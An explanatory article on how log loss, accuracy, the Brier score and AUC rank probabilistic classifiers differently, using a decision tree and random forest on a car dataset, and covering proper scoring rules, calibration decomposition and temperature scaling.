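# Log loss or accuracy: how the choice of score decides which probabilistic classifier looks best

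## Two ways to score a classifier that outputs probabilities

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or tumours into benign and malignant. A *probabilistic classifier* outputs a probability for every class and normally chooses the class with the highest one. Researchers commonly score such a model in two ways, using test cases whose true class they know. *Accuracy* is the fraction of cases in which the model's choice is right, so higher is better. *Log loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class, so lower is better. A model that does well on one score often does well on the other, but the two scores can also rank the same models in opposite order.

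### A tree, a forest and 1,728 cars

For example, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, trained two kinds of classifier on a small public dataset about cars. The dataset, Bohanec's *Car Evaluation Database* (1997), contains 1,728 cars, each described by six attributes (purchase price, maintenance cost, doors, seats, luggage space and safety) and assigned to one of four classes, from "unacceptable" to "very good". The first classifier was a decision tree, which sorts each car through a series of questions about its attributes until it reaches a "leaf" that determines the answer. The second was a random forest, which averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data and with a random choice of attributes at each question. Liu and colleagues trained each model on four fifths of the cars and tested it on the remaining fifth,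 rotating the fifths until every car had been tested once.

The tree won on accuracy, 0.9167 to 0.9039. On log loss it lost by a factor of nine, 3.0035 to 0.3350.

With four classes, a model that ignores the car and gives each class probability 1/4 has a log loss of −ln(1/4) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. A model that gives every car the overall class frequencies (70.0%, 22.2%, 4.0% and 3.8%) scores about 0.836. The tree's log loss of 3 is worse than both, even though it classified eleven cars out of twelve correctly.

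This happens because scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, sets a tree's probability for a class to the share of training cases in the leaf that belong to that class. Unless someone stops it early, training keeps splitting until every leaf holds cases of a single class, so all the shares are 1 or 0. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, trace this observation to work by Zadrozny and Elkan in 2001. For example, if a leaf holds only two training cars, both "acceptable", any new car that lands there gets probability 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for every other class.

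If the new car is "good", the log loss is −ln 0, which is infinite. Software avoids this by replacing the 0 with a tiny number. scikit-learn's *log_loss* function uses the smallest relative step of the computer's number format, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which makes the loss 36.04. The tree's error rate was 1 − 0.9167 = 0.0833, and 0.0833 × 36.04 ≈ 3.00, which matches its log loss. So if Liu and colleagues used this function or one like it, the tree assigned probability 0 to the true class in practically every mistake, and its log loss was roughly its error rate times a constant set by the software.

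The forest made about 22 more mistakes over the whole dataset, but its mistakes added less to the log loss. It gives the true class probability 0 only if every one of its trees does. If 7 trees in 100 give the true class probability 1 and the other 93 give it 0, the forest gives it 0.07, and the loss is 2.66 instead of 36.04.

Certainty was reasonable on this dataset because Bohanec derived the classes from a fixed hierarchy of rules, so the six attributes determine each car's class. A model that had learned the rules perfectly could assign a probability of 1 to the correct class every time and earn a log loss of 0. The tree got one car in twelve wrong, and it assigned a probability of 1 to those predictions too. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in census data on the incomes of 48,842 adults, where no such rules exist. The two models had similar accuracy, but the tree's log loss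 was again much worse.

### The scores on five predictions

Let $p_k$ be the probability that a model gives to class $k$, and $y$ the true class. The model chooses the class with the largest $p_k$, and that probability is its *confidence*. Three scores apply to individual predictions.

The *0/1 loss* is 1 if the chosen class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

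The *log loss* is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gave the true class. It is 0 when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards 0. For a yes/no question, with $p$ the probability of "yes" and $y$ equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", it is $-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$. The average over a test set is the cross-entropy, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists binomial loss and logistic loss as other names for it.

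The *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome: $(p-y)^2$ for a yes/no question. With more classes one sums the squared differences over all of them. (Some papers do this with two classes as well, which doubles the number.)

Here are five patients and a model that estimates the probability that each of them is ill.

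| Patient | Truly ill? | Probability of "ill" | Choice | Confidence | 0/1 loss | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | ill | 0.9 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| B | yes | 0.8 | ill | 0.8 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.04 |
| C | yes | 0.3 | healthy | 0.7 | 1 | 1.204 | 0.49 |
| D | no | 0.4 | healthy | 0.6 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.16 |
| E | no | 0.1 | healthy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.430 | 0.142 |

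The accuracy is 0.8. Patients A and D count equally towards it because the model classified both correctly. But the log loss for D is nearly five times that for A, because the model gave D's correct class a probability of only 0.6.

The "Choice" column depends on a *threshold*, the probability from which "ill" becomes the answer. With two classes, choosing the more probable one amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.35 means that D is also classified as ill, which reduces accuracy to 0.6. The log loss and the Brier score stay the same because the probabilities haven't changed. Other thresholds are common when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use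 it with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Among 894 women, this threshold put 578 in the high-risk group, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and missed 20 malignant tumours. The accuracy was only 0.79, but that may be acceptable to someone who considers a missed cancer worse than unnecessary surgery.

A fourth measure, the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher probability than a random negative one. The table has three ill patients and two healthy ones, so there are six pairs. The model orders all of them correctly except one, in which C, who is ill, gets 0.3 and D, who is healthy, gets 0.4. The AUC is therefore 5/6 ≈ 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Van Calster and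 colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC of 0.91 unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. AUC therefore measures *class separation*, how well a model's outputs tell the classes apart, and does not measure whether the probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. The other three measures are *scoring rules*, functions that assign a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known, whereas AUC has no value for a single patient.

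All the scoring rules above are losses, where lower is better. A *reward* gives the same information, but higher is better. The reward for log loss is minus the loss, $\ln p_y$, which is never above 0. The reward for 0/1 loss is one minus the loss, which is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. The order of the models stays the same, so the forest, with a log reward of −0.3350, is still ahead of the car tree, with −3.0035. The sign matters mainly when reading other work, because Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, find both conventions in the literature. An influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery treats higher as better, while most recent work treats lower as better.

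### The average on a test set and the expected score

Every number so far is an average over particular cases. For $n$ test cases and a loss $\ell$ it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(p_i,y_i).$$

What one usually wants to know is how the model would do on new cases from the same source. For a single case where class $k$ has true probability $q_k$, the *expected score* of a statement $p$ is

$$S(p,q)=\sum_k q_k\,\ell(p,k),$$

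the loss for each possible outcome, weighted by how probable that outcome really is. Nobody can compute it for real data, because nobody knows $q$. The test average is an estimate of it, averaged over cases, and the estimate can mislead.

If an event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always states 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 ≈ 0.611, and one who always states 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.764. The first forecaster would have the better expected score under any strictly proper score, meaning one that gives the true probability a better expected score than any other statement. But if the two are tested on ten cases and the event happens in nine, the average log loss is 0.441 for the first forecaster and 0.325 for the second, so the second scores better. The event happens in nine or more of ten cases about 15% of the time.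 With a hundred cases, it would have to happen at least 82 times for the second forecaster to score better, and the chance of that is below 1%.

The car comparison needs the same caution. Bohanec's 1,728 rows cover every possible combination of the attributes, so there are no further cars to sample, but the results still depend on which cars fall into which fifth. The tree's lead in accuracy was 1.3 percentage points. A rough standard error for one accuracy of that size on 1,728 cases is 0.7 points, so a different split might well have put the forest level or ahead. The log loss gap is far too wide for a different split to close, given how trees compute their probabilities.

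More data would show which model has the better expected accuracy and which has the better expected log loss, but it would not make the two answers agree. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable. All proper scoring rules rank the true model first, but real models are always imperfect, so their order can depend on the score.

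### Over-confident is not the same as confident

Liu and colleagues write that the tree delivered its wrong predictions with "extreme overconfidence". The term describes a set of predictions and can seldom describe a single one, because one mistake can refute a stated probability only if that probability is 1. A model is *over-confident* if its confidence is higher than the share of its choices that are right, and *under-confident* if it is lower. Suppose a model makes a hundred choices at confidence 0.95. If 95 are right, its confidence is justified, despite the five mistakes. If 80 are right, it is over-confident. A model that makes a hundred choices at confidence 0.60 and gets 80 right is under-confident, though its accuracy is the same as that of the over-confident model. If the car tree gave a probability of 1 nearly everywhere, as its log loss suggests, it was over-confident by about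 eight percentage points, but it was also confident and right on eleven cars in twelve.

The same kind of model can be under-confident in one case and over-confident in another. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide shows an under-confident random forest, whose probabilities bunch near 0.2 and 0.9 and rarely come close to 0 or 1. The guide takes its explanation from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. Where the right answer is 0, the average reaches 0 only if every tree outputs 0, and any noisy tree can only pull the average up. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that forests with default settings gave probabilities that were too extreme on artificial data with few attributes and heavily overlapping classes.

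The car example raises three questions. First, how does the probability a model outputs affect its result under each score? Second, what exactly do "smoother" and "more informative" mean in the common claim that log loss is both, compared with accuracy? The claim can't be checked without those definitions. Third, when does log loss rank an over-confident model first, ahead of one that separates the classes better? This can happen even though the over-confident tree in the example ranked last on log loss.

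## Why honest probabilities earn the best expected score

Glenn Brier's score came out of a problem at the US Weather Bureau, where he worked. A forecaster who knows the scoring formula can issue whichever forecast will score well, whatever the weather map suggests. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and he looked for a score that gives forecasters no reason to do it. Classifiers raise the same problem because training adjusts their probabilities to improve a score, so the choice of score affects which probabilities they end up with.

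### Proper and strictly proper

Let $q$ be the true probabilities of the classes and $p$ the probabilities that a forecaster or a model states (the *report*). As before, $S(p,q)$ is the expected loss of stating $p$ when $q$ is true. A loss is *proper* if

$$S(q,q)\le S(p,q)\quad\text{for every }p\text{ and every }q,$$

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when $p=q$. So under a proper loss no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and under a strictly proper loss every other report has a worse one. For a reward the inequality turns round.

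"Proper" alone is a weak condition. A score that gives every forecaster zero, whatever happens, is proper, because all reports tie.

Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) suggested a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates, and statisticians trace the logarithmic score to that paper. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the condition that honest probabilities earn the best expected score. The word "proper" for scores that meet this condition apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, according to Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 technical report, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

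The true probability $q$ can mean either what a forecaster privately believes or how often the event really happens. Under the first meaning, a proper score gives the forecaster no reason to state anything other than $q$. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, has an exercise on the second meaning in which Alice states the true probability of a repeated event, Babur states a different one, and the student must explain why Alice will score better in the long run. This holds only if the score is strictly proper. Under the 0/1 loss, if the true probability is 0.7 and Babur states 0.9, he and Alice always get the same score.

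### An event with a probability of 0.7

Suppose the true probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7. The table shows the expected result of six reports under four scores. The first two scores are losses. The *linear reward* is the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened, so a report of 0.9 scores 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. The last column is the 0/1 reward, which gives half a point for a report of 0.5.

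| Report $p$ | Log loss | Brier score | Linear reward | 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.795 | 0.300 | 0.460 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.580 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.660 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.696 | 0.7 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.7 |

Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest at 0.7. To see that this isn't special to 0.7, write the expected log loss for any true probability $q$ between 0 and 1:

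$$S(p,q)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

Its derivative with respect to the report is

$$-\frac{q}{p}+\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the derivative is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above $q$. The expected loss therefore falls until the reported probability $p$ reaches the true probability $q$, and rises after that.

The expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, and its derivative is $2(p-q)$, which again is zero only at $p=q$. Expanding the expression gives $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on the report $p$, and the second is the penalty for reporting something other than $q$. If $q=0.7$, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both add 0.04 to the expected Brier score, but 0.5 adds 0.082 to the expected log loss and 0.9 adds 0.154. The two scores therefore agree on the best report but can rank the others differently.

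With more than two classes, the proof for log loss needs only the fact that $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. Summing over the classes whose true probability isn't zero,

$$S(q,q)-S(p,q)=\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}\le\sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}-1\right)=\sum_k p_k-1\le 0.$$

Equality holds only when $p_k=q_k$ for every class, so log loss is strictly proper for any number of classes. The gap $S(p,q)-S(q,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

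Brier's article gives an example of ten real forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best to state 0.3 every time, for an average Brier score of 0.21. Stating 0.2 every time gives 0.22, and stating 0 gives 0.30. All three strategies have an accuracy of 0.7, since each amounts to predicting "no rain" every time. The actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, scored 0.095. (Brier summed over both classes, so his own figures are twice as large.)

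### Paying for the probability of the true class

The linear reward looks reasonable, because the more probability a forecaster gives to what happens, the more he earns. But in the example its expected value is

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p,$$

which keeps rising until $p=1$. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain and says so expects 0.58, while one who claims to be certain expects 0.70. If the true probability is below 0.5, the best report is 0. The linear reward is therefore improper, and a model trained on it would learn to state certainties.

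It is also in common use. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, equate it with two measures from machine learning, the mean probability rate and the mean absolute error, which are equivalent for yes/no questions. Meteorologists proposed a similar score in 1999 for forecasts of continuous quantities, based on the probability the forecast gives to a range around the observed value, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that this score isn't proper either.

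Log loss also depends only on the probability given to what happened, so it rewards honest probabilities because of the logarithm. For continuous quantities, Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that, under some regularity conditions, the logarithm is the only proper score of this kind, apart from a change of scale and added terms that the forecast can't affect.

### Is accuracy an improper score?

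Accuracy is a proper score, although people often call it improper. In the example, every report above 0.5 leads to the choice "rain" and has an expected 0/1 reward of 0.7, while every report below 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.3. No report beats the honest one, so the 0/1 reward is proper, but many reports tie with it, so it isn't strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting make this correction in response to posts on the biostatistician Frank Harrell's blog, but they agree with Harrell that the error rate has serious limitations as a performance measure.

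A forecaster scored on accuracy has no reason to lie, but also no reason to report probabilities precisely. A model that gives every rainy-looking day a 0.51 chance of rain gets the same accuracy as one that gives 0.99, whichever is closer to the real frequency.

Accuracy becomes an improper score if the threshold moves away from 0.5. If a patient's true probability of being ill is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.35, the honest report of 0.4 leads to the answer "ill", which is right with probability 0.4. A false report of 0.3 leads to "healthy", which is right with probability 0.6, so the false report has the higher expected accuracy.

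A result by the statistician Leonard Savage from 1971, which Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous, explains these cases with one picture. For yes/no questions, a report $p$ fixes two payments, $R(p,1)$ if the event happens and $R(p,0)$ if it doesn't. Plotted against the true probability $q$, the expected reward of that report, $qR(p,1)+(1-q)R(p,0)$, is a straight line. Let $G(q)$ be the expected reward of the honest report. The reward is proper if the line for each report $p$ touches the curve $G$ at $q=p$ and never rises above it. In other words, $G$ is convex (it curves upwards or is straight) and each line is a tangent:

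$$R(p,1)=G(p)+(1-p)\,G'(p),\qquad R(p,0)=G(p)-p\,G'(p).$$

For the log reward, $G(p)=p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ and $G'(p)=\ln p-\ln(1-p)$, and putting these into the first formula gives $\ln p$, as it should.

For the 0/1 reward, $G(q)$ is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, so its graph is a V. Every report above 0.5 has the same line, which runs along the whole right arm of the V instead of touching it at one point. The reward is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

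The linear reward has $G(q)=q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is strictly convex and, up to a constant, the same curve as for the Brier score summed over both classes. But the lines for fixed reports aren't tangent to this curve. The line for a report of 0.7 is $0.3+0.4q$, which at $q=0.6$ equals 0.54, while the curve is at 0.52. So a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% gets a higher expected reward by reporting 70%.

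### Scores built from decisions

Any decision problem yields a proper score. Start with a set of possible actions and a cost $C(a,k)$ for taking action $a$ when the true class is $k$. The forecaster states $p$, and someone who takes $p$ at face value chooses the action $a_p$ with the lowest expected cost under $p$. Then charge the forecaster what that action really costs:

$$\ell(p,k)=C(a_p,k).$$

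If the true probabilities are $q$, the expected penalty for stating $p$ is the expected loss of $a_p$ under $q$. That can't be lower than the expected loss of $a_q$, because $a_q$ is by definition the action with the lowest expected loss under $q$. Stating $q$ is therefore at least as good as stating any other probabilities. Brehmer and Gneiting credit the general construction to work by Grünwald and Dawid in the 2000s. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe the purpose of the field as motivating a forecaster to be honest and then assessing the forecasts.

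The 0/1 loss comes from the simplest decision, which is to name a class, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Under $p$, naming class $k$ has an expected loss of $1-p_k$, so the best action is to name the class with the highest stated probability, and the score is 1 if that class is wrong and 0 otherwise. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, derive the error rate this way. They also show that it isn't strictly proper, because two models whose probabilities lead to the same decisions get the same score, even though their scores might differ under another set of losses.

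With unequal penalties for the two kinds of error, the same construction gives a proper score at another threshold. Doctors who use ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, with a threshold of 10% are in effect counting an unnecessary operation as 1 and a missed cancer as 9, because operating has the lower expected penalty whenever $1-p$ is below $9p$, where $p$ is the probability of cancer. The 164 women with benign tumours in the high-risk group and the 20 missed cancers then give a total penalty of 164 + 9 × 20 = 344, or 0.38 for each of the 894 women. Operating on all of them would have given 0.51 per woman. Accuracy at a 10% threshold, unlike this score, is not proper.

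Log loss and the Brier score fit the construction too, but there the "action" is itself a set of probabilities, and the best one under $p$ is $p$. One can make this less abstract with a bet, and Gneiting and Raftery mention that researchers have interpreted the log score through gambling returns. Suppose a gambler divides all his money between "rain" and "no rain" and gets back double whatever he put on the right one. If he puts a share $p$ on rain, the logarithm of his money changes on average by $\ln 2$ minus the expected log loss of $p$. With a true probability of 0.7, a 70/30 split makes his money grow in the long run by about 8.6% per bet. A 90/10 split loses about 6.9% per bet, and a 99/1 split roughly halves his money each time. Every different report leads to a different bet, and only the honest one grows fastest, so the score is strictly proper. A decision with a finite list of actions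 can't do this, because a whole range of probabilities leads to the same action. (Averaging over many decisions with different costs can restore strictness, which is another way to arrive at log loss and the Brier score.)

### What propriety does not guarantee

The results above concern the expected score under the true probabilities. Training uses the average score on a finite sample, which behaves like an expected score with the sample's frequencies in place of $q$. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.7 happens in nine of ten training cases. The average log loss of a constant report $p$ is then $-0.9\ln p-0.1\ln(1-p)$, which by the derivation above is lowest at 0.9. The average Brier score is also lowest at 0.9, so a learner that minimises either score perfectly on this sample will be over-confident, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7.

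The decision tree for cars was an extreme case of this, since when all the training cars in a leaf belong to one class, giving that class a probability of 1 earns the best possible score on them. Ferrer and Ramos note that most modern models give well-calibrated probabilities on their own training cases, but that with any overfitting, those outputs don't represent how the model behaves on new cases. They recommend recalibrating on data the model wasn't trained on.

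Choosing between finished models on a small test set has the same weakness, as the earlier comparison of two forecasters on ten cases showed. If nine models each always state one probability, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the event's true probability is 0.7, the model that states 0.7 has the best log loss on ten cases only when the event happens exactly seven times. The chance of that is about 27%.

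More data solves this problem only if one of the available models can output the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery assume that the truth is among the candidates when they argue that the best-scoring model converges to it. If a model can only output 0.5 or 0.9 and the event has a probability of 0.8, the expected log loss is 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.545 for 0.9, so the model will converge to 0.9 and stay over-confident however much data it gets. Waghmare and Ziegel add that proper scores differ in how they behave on finite samples.

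When the forecaster is a person, we must also assume that he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average payment, as Carvalho (2015) points out in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*. Say a forecaster earns one dollar minus his Brier score and values money by its square root, so that losses hurt him more than equal gains please him. If he believes the chance of rain is 70%, his best report is about 65%.

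An honest forecaster can still be badly calibrated, because the probabilities he believes can be wrong. Brier also tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters stated a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale, which is what recalibration does for a classifier.

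## Calibration and class separation inside one number

Brier advised the rain forecasters that they could go on sorting the days as before but state a lower probability for those they had marked 80% or more. The same idea splits any proper loss into the loss that correcting the stated probabilities would remove and the loss that would remain.

If a yes/no classifier always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9 but is right 70% of the time, its expected log loss is 0.765, as with the report of 0.9 in the rain example. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 would lower the loss to 0.611. The difference, 0.154, is the part of the loss due to miscalibration.

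| Score | Output 0.9 | Output corrected to 0.7 | Cost of miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0/1 loss | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The 0/1 loss stays at 0.30 because the model predicts the same class at 0.7 as at 0.9. Miscalibration adds to the 0/1 loss only if the predicted and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold. If the model predicted 0.9 but were right only 40% of the time, correcting the probability to 0.4 would reverse the predicted class and cut the error rate from 0.6 to 0.4, so miscalibration would add 0.2 to the loss.

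Other decisions have other thresholds. Someone who acts only at a probability of 0.8 or more would wrongly act on the 0.9. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states the general rule that predictions are perfectly calibrated exactly when no decision maker who relies on them, whatever the payoffs, could gain by swapping one action for another.

### The formula

Let $p$ be the probabilities that a model outputs for a case, and let $c$ be the actual class frequencies among all the cases for which it outputs exactly $p$. In the example, $p$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.7. As before, $S(p,c)$ is the expected loss of stating $p$ when $c$ is true, and $\ell(p,y)$ is the loss on one case with true class $y$. Then

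$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(p,y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[S(p,c)-S(c,c)]}_{\text{calibration part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[S(c,c)]}_{\text{separation part}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the cases the model may meet.

To derive this, we group the cases by the model's output. In the group that gets $p$, the classes occur with frequencies $c$, so the average loss is $S(p,c)$. Adding and subtracting $S(c,c)$ and averaging over the groups gives the formula. The calibration part can't be negative, because under a proper loss no prediction has a lower average loss than the true frequencies. Both parts are losses, so a low separation part means the model separates the classes well.

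For the Brier score on yes/no questions, the calibration part is the average of $(p-c)^2$ and the separation part is the average of $c(1-c)$. For log loss, the calibration part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between $c$ and $p$, and the separation part is the average entropy of $c$, $-\sum_k c_k\ln c_k$.

Sanders published the decomposition of the Brier score in 1963. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, credits DeGroot and Fienberg with the decomposition of any proper score for yes/no events and extends it to any finite number of classes. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", and machine learning papers often use "refinement" for the separation part.

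Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as two tasks, sorting days into bins and labeling each bin. In their example, it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. The table shows three of their forecasters and adds a fourth, who has the odd and even days reversed.

| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration part | Separation part |
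|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The forecaster who states 75% and 25% sorts the days perfectly but gives them inaccurate probabilities. The forecaster who is always wrong does the same, and anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse his forecasts to make them perfect. His AUC is 0, the worst possible, because AUC depends on the order of the stated probabilities, while the separation part depends only on how the days are sorted into groups.

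### The lowest loss that relabelling can reach

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, rewrote the two parts in a way that makes them easier to measure. Let $g$ be any function that takes the model's output and returns other probabilities in its place. They proved that for every proper loss

$$\text{separation part}=\min_g\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(p),y)],$$

so the separation part is the lowest expected loss that anyone can reach by relabelling the model's outputs. The calibration part is the rest, the model's present loss minus that minimum.

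A relabelling must give every case in a group the same new label $r$, so the group's average loss is $S(r,c)$. Under a proper loss, this average is lowest at $r=c$. The best relabelling therefore replaces each output with the observed frequencies in its group, and the remaining loss is the average of $S(c,c)$. Foster and Hart had already described the separation part of the Brier score in this way. In their example, if it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the best correction changes every 70% to 40%.

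Relabelling a model's outputs can't improve its class separation. If a model gives 0.6 to two patients, one almost certainly ill and the other almost certainly healthy, every relabelling gives both the same number. Relabelling can worsen the separation by giving two different outputs the same label. Improving it requires a different model, or at least different outputs.

The theorem concerns the true frequencies $c$, which are unknown, and searching for the best $g$ on a finite test set can overfit badly. Suppose a model outputs random numbers with so many decimals that no two of a thousand test cases share an output. The best relabelling then gives each case its true class with probability 1, so the remaining loss is 0 and the random numbers appear to separate the classes perfectly. Ferrer and Ramos warn that estimating $c$ from raw test frequencies causes the same problem, and they advise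 fitting the relabelling on data other than the test set.

Berta and colleagues therefore search only a small family of functions. A large family can overfit, which makes the separation part of the loss look too small. If the family is too small, some miscalibration remains and is counted as poor separation.

### Temperature scaling

The smallest useful family has one adjustable number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* as a way to recalibrate classifiers, and called it temperature scaling.

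1. Set aside cases with known classes that the model did not train on, and run the finished model on them.
2. Take the logarithm of every probability it outputs.
3. Multiply all the logarithms by the same positive number $\beta$.
4. Undo the logarithm and divide by the sum, so that the probabilities of each case again add up to 1.
5. Choose the $\beta$ that gives the lowest average log loss on the cases set aside, and use it for all new cases.

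Steps 2 to 4 amount to raising each probability to the power $\beta$ and rescaling. Guo and colleagues do the same thing by dividing the logits by a "temperature" $T = 1/\beta$. A $\beta$ below 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a $\beta$ above 1 moves them towards 0 and 1.

For the model that outputs 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, the best value is $\beta=\ln(0.7/0.3)/\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 0.386$. Raising the two class probabilities to this power gives $0.9^{0.386}\approx 0.960$ and $0.1^{0.386}\approx 0.412$, and normalizing gives $0.960/(0.960+0.412)\approx 0.70$. The log loss falls from 0.765 to 0.611, the lowest that any relabelling could reach here.

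Raising numbers to a positive power keeps them in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. With $\beta=0.5$, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The model is less confident, but its top choice is the same, as it is for every case and every positive $\beta$. With two classes, the order of the cases also stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change either.

The decision tree for cars had a log loss of 3.00, which suggested that it gave its chosen class a probability of 1 almost every time. Temperature scaling cannot change exact zeros, because 0 to any positive power is 0. But once the software has replaced each 0 with 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, a $\beta$ of about 0.097 turns every output into 0.917 for the chosen class and 0.028 for each of the other three. The log loss drops to about 0.378, close to the forest's 0.335, and the accuracy stays at 0.9167. (Fitting $\beta$ on the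 test cars themselves makes this log loss slightly optimistic.) At least 2.6 of the tree's 3.0 therefore came from miscalibration.

A single $\beta$ can't fix every kind of miscalibration. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for half of its cases and is right on 70% of them, and outputs 0.6 for the other half and is right on 60% of them. The first half needs a $\beta$ of 0.386 and the second needs no change. The best single value is about 0.41, which turns 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.6 into 0.54. The model is better overall, but under-confident on the cases where it was calibrated before. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) studies conditions on the data under which temperature scaling provably fails while changes to training still succeed.

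### Two bell curves

In one simple model of the data, temperature scaling is exactly the best relabelling. Berta and colleagues assume two equally common classes, positive and negative, whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread and centres on opposite sides of zero. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, the score $t$, and outputs $p = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ as the probability of "positive". The score is therefore the log-odds of the predicted probability, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

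The scores also follow a normal distribution within each class, with mean $m$ for positive cases and $-m$ for negative ones, and standard deviation $b$ in both. Everything therefore depends on $m$ and $b$.

- The *alignment* $a=2m/b$ is the gap between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. It is largest when the weights point in the best possible direction. Berta and colleagues call it the "expertise level".
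- The *weight norm* $b$ is the length of the list of weights, measured relative to the spread of the features. They call it the "confidence level".

Doubling all the weights doubles both $m$ and $b$, so it leaves $a$ unchanged while every score moves twice as far from zero.

The classifier chooses "positive" when the score is above 0. It gets a positive case wrong when the score falls more than $m$, or $m/b=a/2$ standard deviations, below its centre. Negative cases are symmetric, so the error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. This formula doesn't include the weight norm. The error rate is 15.9% for $a=2$ and 6.7% for $a=3$.

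For calibration, compare the stated log-odds with the true ones. The true log-odds of a case with score $t$ are the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two bell curves at $t$:

$$\frac{(t+m)^2-(t-m)^2}{2b^2}=\frac{2m}{b^2}\,t=\frac{a}{b}\,t.$$

The classifier outputs $t$, so it is calibrated when $b=a$, over-confident when $b>a$ and under-confident when $b<a$. With two classes, temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by $\beta$, so setting $\beta=a/b$ calibrates the classifier perfectly without changing its separation.

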